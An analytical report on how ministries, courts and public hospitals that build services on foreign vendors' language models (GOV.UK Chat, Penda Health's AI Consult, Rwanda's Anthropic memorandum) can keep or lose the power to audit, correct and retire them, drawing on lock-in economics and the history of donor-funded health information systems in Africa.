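# Public Bodies That Rely on Foreign AI Vendors, and Whether They Can Still Audit, Correct or Retire the Models

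## What does a public body depend on when it uses a foreign vendor's model?

Public bodies (institutions that act for the state, such as ministries, courts and public hospitals) have begun to build services on AI models owned by companies abroad. Most of these are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. An *externally maintained model* is one that someone other than its user trains, updates and usually hosts. The public body provides the interface, instructions and staff, but it depends on the vendor for the model, and the vendor decides when to change it.

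In May 2026 the British government opened GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance, to users of its app, which had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The chatbot runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Rwanda's government signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic in February 2026. According to Anthropic, the memorandum covers support for the Ministry of Health, gives government developers access to Claude with training and usage credits, and includes an earlier education agreement that provided 2,000 licences for teachers. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, also runs a programme for governments. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) counted 18 initiatives under that programme by June 2026. The count is based on public announcements,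 and some of the projects may achieve little, as OpenAI has already shelved its British data-centre scheme.

### One request, layer by layer

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used in Nairobi that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during the visit. Penda Health, which runs it, is a private social enterprise with 16 clinics, but a public hospital that wanted such a tool would need the same parts. *GOV.UK Chat*, an entry that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025 about its pilot, gives more detail on hosting.

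When a clinician enters a complaint, findings or a diagnosis in the clinic's electronic record system and leaves that field, the system sends her notes so far to the model. A green, yellow or red mark comes back in under three seconds on average, and she must acknowledge a red one before she can continue. Penda and the supplier of its record system control this layer. They changed the system to send the notes earlier after tests showed that advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient. Kenyan law governs this layer, and Kenya's Ministry of Health approved the study.

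Before sending the notes to the model, the software puts them in a prompt. Penda's prompt describes the clinics, summarises the relevant clinical guidelines, sets the task and gives worked examples of red, yellow and green answers. GOV.UK Chat's prompt also includes text from government web pages. Its team has split roughly 100,000 pages into about 700,000 passages, and the software selects the ones closest in meaning to each question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The body that writes the prompt can change it within hours, under its own country's law, but whoever runs the model has to process the whole text.

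The next layer is the cloud host, the company whose machines run the model. Penda's tool uses *API access*, meaning that it sends requests to a model Penda does not hold. GOV.UK Chat uses Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models. The pilot's privacy notice, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), states that the DSIT unit in charge controls the accounts where the model sits, that Anthropic has no access to the data and that processing takes place in the EU. A British citizen's question therefore involves three legal systems, because British data protection law binds the department, EU law applies where the machines are, and American law applies to AWS as an American company. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend a customer that breaks its rules or fails to answer its queries.

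A public body also depends on the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DSIT listed Claude Sonnet 4 in a version dated 14 May 2025. Fixing a service to one dated version, called *version pinning*, prevents updates from changing its behaviour for as long as the vendor offers that version. Neither Penda nor DSIT can read or alter the weights. DSIT wrote that "GOV.UK do not train this model" and that the team watches for updates that might affect the service. The vendor may supply the model abroad only if the law of its home state allows it.

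Filters check the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Some belong to the public body. GOV.UK Chat, for example, rejects questions that contain an email address or a card number, and a second pass through a language model checks each answer. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into improper answers during two pilots. Other filters belong to the vendor or host. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, customers who use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud can adjust how severe a passage must be before the filter blocks it, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the default filter off. These thresholds matter to a clinic that handles self-harm or sexual assault.

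Every request also leaves logs, usually in more than one place. Penda's clinical leaders could inspect the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 model calls a day, and DSIT keeps questions and answers for 12 months. The vendor may keep its own copy, which is subject to the laws it must follow. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if a law requires it. Customers can apply for zero retention, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models.

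Such terms can change when a new model is released, as they did on Bedrock in June 2026. Until then, Anthropic never saw what Bedrock customers sent to Claude. Its new model, Fable 5, came with a condition that AWS pass prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that security teams had no advance notice. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores the material and does any human review itself, and shares nothing with Anthropic, though Anthropic still decides which customers may have zero retention. Older Claude models kept their old terms throughout. The British promise that Anthropic sees nothing therefore applied only to a particular model on a particular host, and a body that upgrades has to read the terms again.

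### The powers to audit, correct and retire

Auditing a system means having people independent of the vendor examine how it behaves and why. To examine how it behaves, a public body needs its own logs, test questions with known good answers, a version that stays fixed during the test, and a contract that permits testing. DSIT's team wrote sets of questions paired with ideal answers. Penda's quality staff read 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of their tool and found no unsafe advice. To examine why a system behaves as it does, a body needs more, such as the model's weights or the vendor's internal records, which neither DSIT nor Penda has.

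An evaluation can also easily lose its independence from the vendor. In the later Nairobi study, 108 doctors rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, but OpenAI chose the doctors, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A vendor's study is still not an audit, even though blinding removes one large source of bias.

*Correcting* a system means getting a known fault fixed and confirming that the fix works. This requires control of the layer that contains the fault, and tests to rerun afterwards. Penda's tool at first raised too many red alerts over incomplete patient histories, and staff fixed this by rewriting the instructions and examples, which they could do without OpenAI. If the model had misread a local drug name however they phrased the prompt, they could have tried a workaround or another model, but only OpenAI could have repaired GPT-4o.

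A public body *retires* a system when it stops using it at a time of its own choosing while keeping the public service running. To do this, it needs a replacement or a workable manual procedure, its own copy of the data and prompts, and staff who know how the service fits together. It must also be able to afford the *switching cost*, the one-off expense of converting data, testing, retraining, and running the old and new systems side by side. A customer is in *vendor lock-in* when that cost keeps it with a supplier despite better offers or poor service. Legal authority alone does not help much. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, points out that a state can keep jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to change providers without disrupting it.

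The model may be the easiest part to replace. Penda designed its tool to work with any general model, and GOV.UK Chat ran on the technology behind ChatGPT before it moved to Claude. But GOV.UK Chat switched during development and trials, when problems would have affected few people. Switching in a service with hundreds of thousands of registered users would be a harder test of how easily the model can be replaced.

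### Four ways to run a model

How far a public body can audit, correct or retire a model depends heavily on who holds the weights and who runs the machines. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so others can run and modify it on their own machines. If the developer doesn't publish the weights, the model is *closed*.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Audit | Correct | Retire |
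|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access to a closed model | Vendor or its cloud host | Tests of answers only | Prompts and documents; the vendor does the rest | Body can leave, but the vendor can end the version first |
| Closed model hosted in the country | Vendor or a licensed operator | Tests of answers only | Much the same as API access | Depends on the licence and the operator |
| Open-weight model run by a contractor | Anyone, including the contractor | Experts of the body's choice can open the model | Contractor can retrain it | Body can take the model to another contractor |
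| Open-weight model run in-house | The body | As above, with all logs in hand | Own staff, if it has them | Own timetable |

GOV.UK Chat belongs in the top row, although a cloud host stands between the department and the vendor. Hosting in the country can keep records under local control, but as Meinhardt and colleagues note, OpenAI's arrangements with governments do not allow them to inspect or modify the underlying systems. Local hosting is also not available everywhere. OpenAI lists ten regions where customers can have their data stored, none of them in Africa or Latin America, and it promises to do the computing locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates.

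The options in the lower rows reduce dependence on the vendor, but they also shift some of it elsewhere. A contractor can lock in a customer just as a vendor can, and a public body that runs its own model needs machines and engineers for as long as the service lasts.

### Why governments buy abroad

The best models come from very few places. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the United States and China's combined share of the relevant computing power at about 90 per cent, and the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can supply every layer of AI itself, and warns that home-grown systems may perform worse and leave public money stranded. The two think tanks behind that report take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft,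 which stand to gain from such a conclusion. But *Sovereign by necessity?*, which treats dependence as a national security exposure, also concludes that almost no one can train models at the leaders' pace.

Waiting also carries risks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. It is less clear whether their patients recovered better. Later, 3.8 per cent of those patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, a health ministry that refused such a tool until it could build its own model would be accepting avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

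Buying abroad also saves time and scarce staff. Without training a model, Penda moved from a tool that clinicians had to call up with a button in February 2024 to one that ran in the background of every visit by January 2025. Rwanda's memorandum includes training for government developers. The savings have limits, since GOV.UK Chat still took two and a half years of development and trials.

The case for a foreign vendor is more mixed on price. A customer that rents access avoids buying machines, but local guarantees cost extra. OpenAI, for example, charges 10 per cent more for its newer models when a customer wants data kept in a chosen region. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI public services ran on the operator's own premises with modest computing power and money. A ministry that wants a narrow service may not need the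 most capable model on the market, in which case the price argument for a foreign vendor is much weaker.

### What "foreign" adds to ordinary outsourcing

Much of this dependence would exist with a domestic vendor too. A rough test is to imagine that the same company, with the same contract, moved its headquarters and machines into the customer's country. The effects that would disappear are *foreign effects*, and those that would remain are *vendor effects*. Closed weights, filters that need approval and versions that expire are all vendor effects. The change to Bedrock's terms in June 2026 was also a vendor effect, because it applied to American customers as well.

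A public body depends on courts that can enforce its rights against the vendor. A Kenyan judge can order a Kenyan software firm to open its records and can have its property seized if it refuses. If the company has no office or assets in Kenya, the order's effect depends on whether a foreign court will enforce it. This problem varies by country and vendor. DSIT gives a British company registration number for Anthropic, so there is at least a local entity to sue, even if the people who can change the model work elsewhere. A court also needs a binding commitment to enforce. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that DSIT officials describe their partnerships with AI vendors as "collaborations" rather than "procurement", and a memorandum of understanding like Rwanda's usually creates few binding duties.

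A public body that uses a foreign vendor's model also depends on the laws of the vendor's country. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest orders to suspend their European services and to pay compensation for certain disclosures. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that local hosting does not remove the exposure. Export law can cut off the model itself, as in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Changing supplier offers little protection against these risks, because an American vendor's strongest rivals are mostly American too. GOV.UK Chat showed that it could change vendors when it moved from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's, but it remained just as exposed to the United States.

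Small customers have little influence over large suppliers anywhere. A district hospital in the vendor's own country may have no more influence as a customer than one in Kigali, but the vendor cannot ignore that country's regulators and legislators. Britain is a big enough foreign market that Anthropic's engineers advised on the design of GOV.UK Chat. A government that mainly buys a few thousand licences has much less to bargain with when it wants a fault fixed or an old version kept running.

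## How does dependence weaken oversight?

A public body can lose control over a vendor's model even if the vendor hides nothing and keeps to its contract. As leaving the vendor gets more expensive, the vendor has less reason to act on the body's complaints. Checking the model then seems less worthwhile, and in time the staff who could do it find other work. Economists studied the first part of this process long before public bodies used language models.

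### Why leaving gets expensive

Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) that switching costs arise when a customer would have to repeat for a new seller an investment that works only with the current one. The investment may be equipment, or time spent learning a product or setting up a relationship. A ministry that uses a language model invests in prompts that suit that model, tests whose results hold only for that model, and staff who know where it tends to go wrong. Such costs have tied governments to suppliers before. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of US federal agencies' mainframe computer purchases in the 1970s. He found that agencies tended to return to their existing vendor, even after he allowed for other reasons the two might suit each other.

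These investments matter because contracts have gaps. Williamson (2009) argues in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that every complex contract is incomplete because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. Many firms may bid for the first contract, but few can compete at renewal once the customer has made investments that would lose their value with another supplier. The supplier can then worsen the terms, which economists call *hold-up*. A careful tender doesn't prevent this, because some of the investment builds up later, as people learn on the job.

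Williamson assumed that most people keep their word most of the time, and that cooperation breaks down when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high. A newly discovered fault in a hospital's model could be such an event, because repairing it costs the vendor money, the contract may not mention the repair, and the hospital cannot leave the vendor quickly.

Dependence can worsen a service even if the price stays the same. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) imagines an African government that hires a French company to run its water system for 30 years. If the government signals that it will renew the contract, the company has less to fear from competitors and can let the service slip, but if renewal is in doubt, the company has a reason to neglect the pipes. The dispute over Ghana's health records is a real case of a government at odds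 with a supplier it depended on.

Lock-in does not always leave the customer worse off overall. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for a customer who will buy twice. Supplying the customer costs *c* each time, and switching sellers costs the customer *s*. The seller that wins the first sale can charge just under *c* + *s* for the second, because its rival would have to sell at a loss to win the customer over. Both sellers foresee that profit, so they bid the price of the first sale down to *c* − *s*. The customer pays 2*c* in total, the same as with no switching cost.

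Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and warn that early competition often fails to return all of the later profit to the customer. Even when it does, the discount goes to whoever holds the budget in the first year, while patients or taxpayers may bear a later decline in quality. The usage credits that Anthropic gave Rwanda's developers resemble an introductory bargain, but that doesn't prove a rip-off will follow.

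### A ministry that stays

A hypothetical ministry pays its vendor 2.0 million a year for a service that a rival would provide for 1.5 million. Switching would save the ministry 2.0 million over four years but cost 2.8 million. It stays with its vendor because it would lose 0.8 million by leaving.

If the vendor knows these figures, it also knows how far it can go. Spread over four years, 0.8 million comes to 0.2 million a year, so the vendor can raise its price to almost 2.2 million before leaving pays. That ceiling equals the rival's price plus one year's share of the switching cost:

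1.5 + (2.8 ÷ 4) = 2.2 million a year

The vendor can also use the same margin to refuse terms the ministry wants, instead of raising the price. If the ministry values audit rights at 0.2 million a year, the vendor can withhold them and still keep the customer. It could also raise the price by 0.1 million and refuse rights worth another 0.1 million. A price rise shows up in the accounts, where a finance ministry or a parliament may question it, but a refused audit does not.

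Over six years, moving would save the ministry 3.0 million against a cost of 2.8 million, so it would leave. If it could plan only two years ahead, the ceiling on the vendor's price would rise to 2.9 million. A public body with short budgets is therefore easier for a vendor to exploit than one that can count savings over a longer period. A contract that fixes the price for the whole term would help, but only with the price and any other terms it specifies.

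The ministry's calculation may also omit most of the harm. Suppose an audit would prevent 1.0 million a year in harm to patients, but only 0.1 million of that reaches the ministry as complaints and legal bills. The ministry will accept the vendor's refusal to allow an audit, because 0.1 million is within the 0.2 million margin. But if the rival vendor would allow the audit, switching would bring the public benefits of 6.0 million over four years at a cost of 2.8 million.

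Almost all of this applies to domestic vendors too, since they could make the same calculations. The exception is that court judgments are harder to enforce abroad. This can make hold-up worse because, as Williamson notes, the possibility of going to court limits what either side can threaten.

### Why a locked-in customer checks less

So far the ministry knows what an audit is worth and simply cannot insist on one. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, go a step further and ask whether a locked-in customer would bother to monitor the system at all. They set out a mathematical model with two players, a vendor and a customer, and a regulator that follows fixed rules. Events happen in this order:

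1. The vendor chooses a level of auditability, *t*, meaning how open the system is to inspection. It also chooses a level of mitigation, *e*, meaning work that actually reduces harm.
2. The customer adopts the system only if *t* reaches a required minimum, the procurement floor. It then decides how much monitoring, *m*, to do.
3. Harm occurs with probability *q* = *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk without any mitigation. Usable evidence emerges with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−*αt* − *βm*), which rises with both auditability and monitoring. The constants *α* and *β* measure how much each of them helps.

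The payoffs, once the customer has adopted the system, are:

Vendor: *B* − cost of *t* − cost of *e* − *λF* × *q* × (*p* + *Δ*)

Customer: *V* − *I* − cost of *m* − *κ* × *q* × [1 − *p* × *δ* ÷ (1 + *s*)]

*B* and *V* are what each side gains from adoption, and *I* is the customer's cost of integrating the system. *λF* is the scale of the penalty for harm, and *Δ* is the vendor's exposure to independent audits. *κ* measures the customer's loss from harm, and *δ* is the share of that loss the customer can recover, for example as compensation, when it has evidence. The switching cost is *s*.

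Lock-in reduces what a customer can recover when it has evidence. The share it recovers is *δ* ÷ (1 + *s*), where *s* is its switching cost. A customer with no switching cost recovers the full *δ*, but at *s* = 9 it recovers only a tenth of that, because its threat to leave is hardly credible. Monitoring then brings in less but costs the same, so the customer does less of it. The vendor anticipates that less monitoring will mean less evidence and a lower expected penalty, so it has less reason to spend money on mitigation.

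The vendor also has no reason to be more open than the rules require. Once it has met the minimum procurement requirements and won the customer, extra auditability costs money and makes a penalty more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but does less mitigation than would be best for society. A ministry could then have complete documentation for a system that harms more people than it should.

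Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with made-up values. They set the risk without mitigation at 0.6, the procurement floor at 0.2 and most other constants at 1. With these values, society does best by preventing all the harm, which takes mitigation of 0.6.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
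| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier exit, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier exit and strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Making exit easier cuts the harm by about 27 per cent. In the last row the customer also does no monitoring, but this is reasonable because there is no harm left to find.

In the same equations, as the switching cost grows without limit, monitoring falls toward zero and the probability of harm rises toward 0.42. With no switching cost, the probability is still about 0.21. Under these values, lock-in can double the probability of harm, but removing it would not eliminate the risk. Burnat and Davidson therefore describe lock-in as an amplifier. The deeper problem is that penalties depend on evidence, and the vendor controls much of it.

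In the model, strong independent audits can solve that problem however locked in the customer is, because they expose the vendor without relying on the customer. But they work only if someone can enforce a penalty. The penalty term *λF* multiplies the whole effect of monitoring and audits on the vendor's payoff, so if it falls to zero, the vendor has no reason to mitigate, however good the evidence is.

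Burnat and Davidson do not discuss foreign vendors, but a vendor's location could affect two terms in their model. A regulator that cannot collect a fine abroad has a low *λF*, and a customer that must sue abroad may recover a smaller share, *δ*. If *δ* falls from 1 to 0.5 while the switching cost is 1, the customer's incentive to monitor falls as much as it would if *δ* stayed at 1 and the switching cost rose to 3. A foreign vendor could therefore weaken monitoring even if replacing it cost no more than replacing a local one.

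The model has serious limits. It is static, so it leaves out the risk that neglect now will lose the vendor customers later. It includes only one vendor and treats the switching cost as fixed, although in reality competition, regulation and the vendor's design choices all affect that cost. Nobody has yet tested the model on data. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying whether customers monitor more after a rule makes switching easier, but until someone does so, the figures in the table only illustrate the model's logic.

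The model also assumes that monitoring has only one use, which is to gather evidence against the vendor. Clinics monitor for other reasons too. Penda's staff monitored their tool to improve their own prompts, and a hospital may monitor to protect patients directly, by telling staff to ignore a certain kind of advice. Lock-in would mainly weaken the motive to investigate faults that only the vendor can repair, and would not remove these other motives.

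### Losing the people who could judge

A customer's ability to monitor can decline, although Burnat and Davidson treat it as fixed. People learn how a system works largely by maintaining it. When a supplier takes over that work, its staff gain the knowledge, and the public body's own experts may leave with nobody to replace them.

Dependence has weakened oversight even in Denmark, one of the most advanced countries in digital government. In *Digitalisation and the (Unintended) illegal outsourcing of legislative and administrative power*, the legal scholars Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen report that the Danish tax minister told parliament in 2014 that the tax authorities had lost insight into and control over more than 200 of their systems. Only the private suppliers knew enough to describe how the systems made decisions or to change them. The two scholars conclude that some power to decide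 citizens' cases had unofficially passed to those suppliers.

In 2017 the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman took up a related problem with NemID, the national digital identity system. He held that private companies could develop and run such critical infrastructure only with parliament's explicit acceptance, even if the government had followed procurement law. This requirement protects parliament's authority over the decision to outsource, but it does not restore the engineering staff that a tax office has lost.

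The British government has too few people who can manage suppliers. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) puts public spending on digital technology at £14 billion a year or more. The government's commercial network has about 6,000 people, of whom 15 manage relations with the 19 largest digital suppliers. Officials told the auditors that departments work hard to sign a contract and then neglect it. Digital chiefs in several departments said that colleagues could leave them out of procurement decisions or bring them in only after the contract was signed. Commercial teams sometimes removed requirements that specialists considered essential for maintenance and counted this as a saving.

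The auditors call what is missing an "intelligent client", a customer that understands what it is buying well enough to specify it and judge the result. The government has since started several schemes to build these skills. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), sent in June, said it was still unclear how these schemes would ensure that departments had the expertise they needed.

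The British evidence that outsourcing causes the loss of in-house experts is weaker than the Danish evidence. The National Audit Office also blames limits on staff numbers and a worldwide shortage of digital skills, so Britain might lack these experts even if it had outsourced less. Whatever the cause, a department without them will struggle to tell whether a vendor's explanation of a fault is sound.

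Losing expertise also makes it harder to leave the vendor. Suppose the invented ministry no longer has anyone who understands how its service fits together, and would have to pay consultants 0.4 million to find out before it could move. Its switching cost rises to 3.2 million and the vendor's price ceiling to 2.3 million a year. Monitoring also becomes less productive, because the remaining staff are less likely to recognise a fault. The loss of skill and the lock-in then reinforce each other, which a static model cannot represent.

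Lost expertise may be harder to rebuild when the vendor is foreign. A ministry can sometimes hire people from its supplier, but that is difficult when they live in another country and earn much more than a civil servant.

Coding agents could reduce dependence on vendors by letting small teams build software they would once have had to buy. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that this changes the kind of dependence more than it removes it, because the organisation owns its code but relies on an outside company's AI to write and maintain it. Klotz also cites the common estimate that running, maintaining and retiring software accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of its lifetime cost. The analysis is conceptual and concerns companies, but a ministry that built software cheaply and had nobody able to review the code would face the same difficulty.

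### Does a large vendor get better scrutiny?

On one view, relying on a large foreign vendor could improve oversight. A small ministry's own system may be watched only by the few people who built it. Thousands of customers use a large vendor's model, and academics, journalists and regulators look for its faults. If one of them finds a serious error and the vendor fixes it, everyone benefits, including a ministry that does no testing.

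There is a good case for buying from vendors. Klotz points out that they can spread the cost of maintenance and regulatory compliance across all their customers, which is one reason he expects organisations to keep buying systems for heavily regulated work. The National Audit Office found that British departments tended to build special products for needs they only believed to be unique. It also found that many older government systems had deteriorated, and owning a system does not help much if nobody maintains it.

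Burnat and Davidson's model also supports the argument. They count journalists, civil society groups and academics as possible contributors to independent audit, which works whether or not the customer is locked in. If these outsiders were strong enough, a ministry could stop monitoring and still be safe. But Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors who lack independence or proper access add little.

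Farrell and Klemperer's work on pricing suggests another form of protection. A seller that must charge old and new customers the same price can't fully exploit the old ones without driving away the new ones. Something similar may apply to quality, because a vendor that serves one version of a model to everybody can't let it deteriorate only for the customers who are stuck with it.

This protection covers only the terms and needs that customers have in common. A vendor can negotiate audit rights, support and the speed of repairs with each customer separately, so it can give a locked-in ministry worse terms than it offers a customer it is still trying to win. Other customers' tests also do little to catch local problems. An American hospital that checks a model's advice on drug doses has no reason to check it in Kinyarwanda or against Rwanda's treatment guidelines. Each customer may also assume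 that the others are checking the model.

When many customers rely on a few vendors, one fault or political decision can affect them all. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reports that a committee of British MPs warned in June that relying on a handful of American providers could leave the government's digital plans at the mercy of foreign actors. Outside scrutiny might reveal this risk, but it would not give a department another supplier.

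Williamson sensibly argues that an existing arrangement should be compared only with alternatives that someone could actually put in place, and that the comparison should include the cost of switching. For a ministry with no engineers, the realistic alternative to a large vendor may be a neglected system of its own. The vendor's many customers will probably find general faults sooner than the ministry would, but they are unlikely to find faults that matter only in the ministry's clinics. The ministry therefore still needs its own test cases and a few people who can interpret the results.

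## Why do donor-funded health information systems last or lapse?

Health ministries in poorer countries depended on outsiders for software long before they could buy a language model. Donors have paid for many of their *health information systems*, which collect and process data on patients, disease outbreaks, supplies and staff. The money usually lasts a few years, so many ministries have already had to repair, replace or do without software that somebody else wrote and paid for. In evaluations of aid, *sustainability* means that a system keeps working after the outside funding ends.

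### Design and reality

The best-known explanation of why such projects fail comes from Heeks, in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003). He blames the *design-reality gap*, an oversized gap between a project's design and local conditions. A designer in the capital may assume steady electricity, clerks who have used a computer and a budget for repairs. If a district clinic has none of these, the software may work as planned and still be useless there. Heeks also sets out steps for finding and narrowing these gaps before they cause a project to fail.

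He also estimated how often e-government projects in developing countries fail, and *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes his figures. He classed 35 per cent as total failures, which were never put into use or were abandoned at once. Another 50 per cent were partial failures, which missed their main goals or had serious unwanted effects, and 15 per cent were successes.

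These estimates are rough and cover e-government in general. In *Health information systems* (2006), Heeks found the evidence on rates of success and failure in health weak, although he still considered failure an important problem. His categories also don't measure how long a system lasts. A project that met its goals in its second year would count as a success even if it shut down in its fourth, and a system that ran for twenty years would count as a partial failure if it had serious side effects.

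Software that fits local conditions may still disappoint the people it was meant to serve. *The origins of failure* studies how this can happen, using a well-implemented ration-card system in Kerala, India, that seemed to match its users' reality. A system can also stay in place despite fitting poorly. Kapepo, Van Belle and Weimann (2025), in *WhatsApp as an improvisation of health information systems*, trace the use of WhatsApp in southern African public hospitals to gaps between the design of the official systems and the reality in which they are used. A ministry could list an official system as running while staff did the work elsewhere.

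### Two ministries that could not repair their software

*The Challenges of Sustainability of Health Information Systems in Developing Countries* (Kimaro and Nhampossa, 2004) focuses more on who controlled the software. It compares the relations between the ministry of health, the software developer and the donors in Tanzania and Mozambique.

In 1997 Tanzania's ministry decided to replace a faulty database that it had built with an outside consultant. It hired a local software company, which wrote a new program and delivered it to all 20 regions in 2000. The donor paid the company directly, apparently because it did not trust the ministry. The ministry and the company had no formal agreement on how to check that the program was complete, or on who would maintain it.

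Users found that they could not add new data items, sort records or check entries for errors, and some reports did not work. The company fixed none of the faults reported in June 2001. It treated repairs as extra work, and the ministry had no money to pay for them. The company also controlled the source code, so the ministry could not make the repairs itself. The ministry's unit had seven staff, three of whom were away studying or combining study with work, and it simply filed the fault reports. In 2002, two years after the rollout, a technical review recommended replacing the program.

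Mozambique's health ministry had more control at first. In 1992 it introduced software written by a foreign expert who worked inside the ministry. He aimed to combine data from more than ten health programmes but managed only two, immunisation and maternal and child health. He developed the program without involving local people, and when his contract ended and he went home, nobody could maintain it. The other health programmes used money from various donors to set up separate systems that could not share data. In 2002 the health minister complained that he had inherited a "ministry of projects". That year another foreign expert added a spreadsheet system to bring the data together, but it did not check the old program's output and so passed on its errors.

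The ministries in Tanzania and Mozambique were both still using their software when Kimaro and Nhampossa studied them, but could no longer correct it. In Tanzania, only the supplier could change the program. The supplier was a domestic firm, so the ministry's loss of control came from depending on a vendor, but not a foreign one. In Mozambique, nobody could change the program. The problem there was partly one of foreign dependence, because the developer had left the country, although a local programmer might also have left for a better job.

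Kimaro and Nhampossa had a stake in their conclusion because they worked within the Health Information Systems Project (HISP), a research network that was designing new software for both countries. Their account of Tanzania is still fairly reliable, because the list of faults and the advice to replace the program came from earlier evaluations, including the ministry's own.

### Three systems that had spread nationwide

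A later study, *Sustainability of health information systems* (Moucheraud, Schwitters and colleagues, 2017), looked at systems that had done better, including patient records in Malawi and Zambia and a register of health workers in Zimbabwe. Malawi's system had registered 1.9 million people by 2014. Zambia's ran in about a third of the country's 1,800 health facilities and gave patients a card that carried their records between clinics. All three systems received money from PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV/AIDS.

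Between July and November 2013, the researchers interviewed 58 people, including officials, clinic staff and software developers, for about an hour each. They asked about 13 factors that earlier research had linked to sustainability. The table shows seven of them.

| Factor | What should help a system last | What interviewees reported |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Several sources besides donors, especially national ones | Heavy dependence on outside money, though governments had begun to pay for some supplies and IT officers |
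| Training | Strong emphasis on it | Extensive training, but high staff turnover and too few technical skills |
| Local power to modify | Users can adapt the system to local needs | One centrally designed system was of limited use on site; flexible systems fell behind users' requests |
| Project champion | Someone effective promotes the system | Ministries gave verbal support but were slow to take over; some hospital staff pushed harder |
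| Integration | The system is part of the host institution's normal work | Staff in all three countries kept duplicate paper records |
| Institutional capacity | Strong local institutions | Organisations outside government ran the systems and dealt with most faults |
| Other projects | Few similar ones | Rival systems appeared in one country despite an official standard |

Modifying a system locally turned out to be harder than the theory suggests. Developers had to spend time on each clinic's request, and differences between sites slowed new releases. Users complained more about slow improvements in countries where the managing organisation's staff had to install upgrades in person. Some users of one system were trained to solve technical problems on the spot, which shortened interruptions.

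The paper records were a sign of distrust. One interviewee had seen an earlier system shut down for lack of funds and now required paper copies "in case this thing crashes". Keeping both sets of records added to the workload that the computers were supposed to reduce, which made the new systems seem less useful. But the paper also gave clinics something to fall back on. At one facility that had not kept up its paper records, an interviewee said that a "sudden stop would be a disaster". Integrating a system into daily work helps it last but also makes its failure more damaging. A ministry that wants to be able to retire a system may have to pay for some duplicate record-keeping.

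Moucheraud and colleagues could study only whether the systems were likely to survive, because the donors were still paying for them. They also chose systems that had already spread widely, which probably made the results look better than average. Some of the interviewers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US agency that channelled the money. Interviewees therefore had reasons both to praise the projects and to stress that they needed more support, as one did in telling the visitors, "Without you people, we are done."

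### Uganda's halt on new projects

Donors can also leave a ministry with too many systems. A map shown by the World Bank marked more than 50 trials of digital health tools in Uganda. According to *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health*, trials in that period often aimed only to show that an idea could work, with little thought about running it nationwide. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda* reports that most such projects stayed small or stalled when donors stopped paying.

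In January 2012 Uganda's Ministry of Health issued order ADM 45/273/01. According to Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights organisation CEHURD, it halted new digital health projects, subject to certain approval procedures, until the ministry had written policy guidelines. Some later accounts make the measure sound harsher. *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings*, for example, says the government stopped mobile-health pilots across the country. In Zere's account, the order covered more than mobile phones but applied only to new projects.

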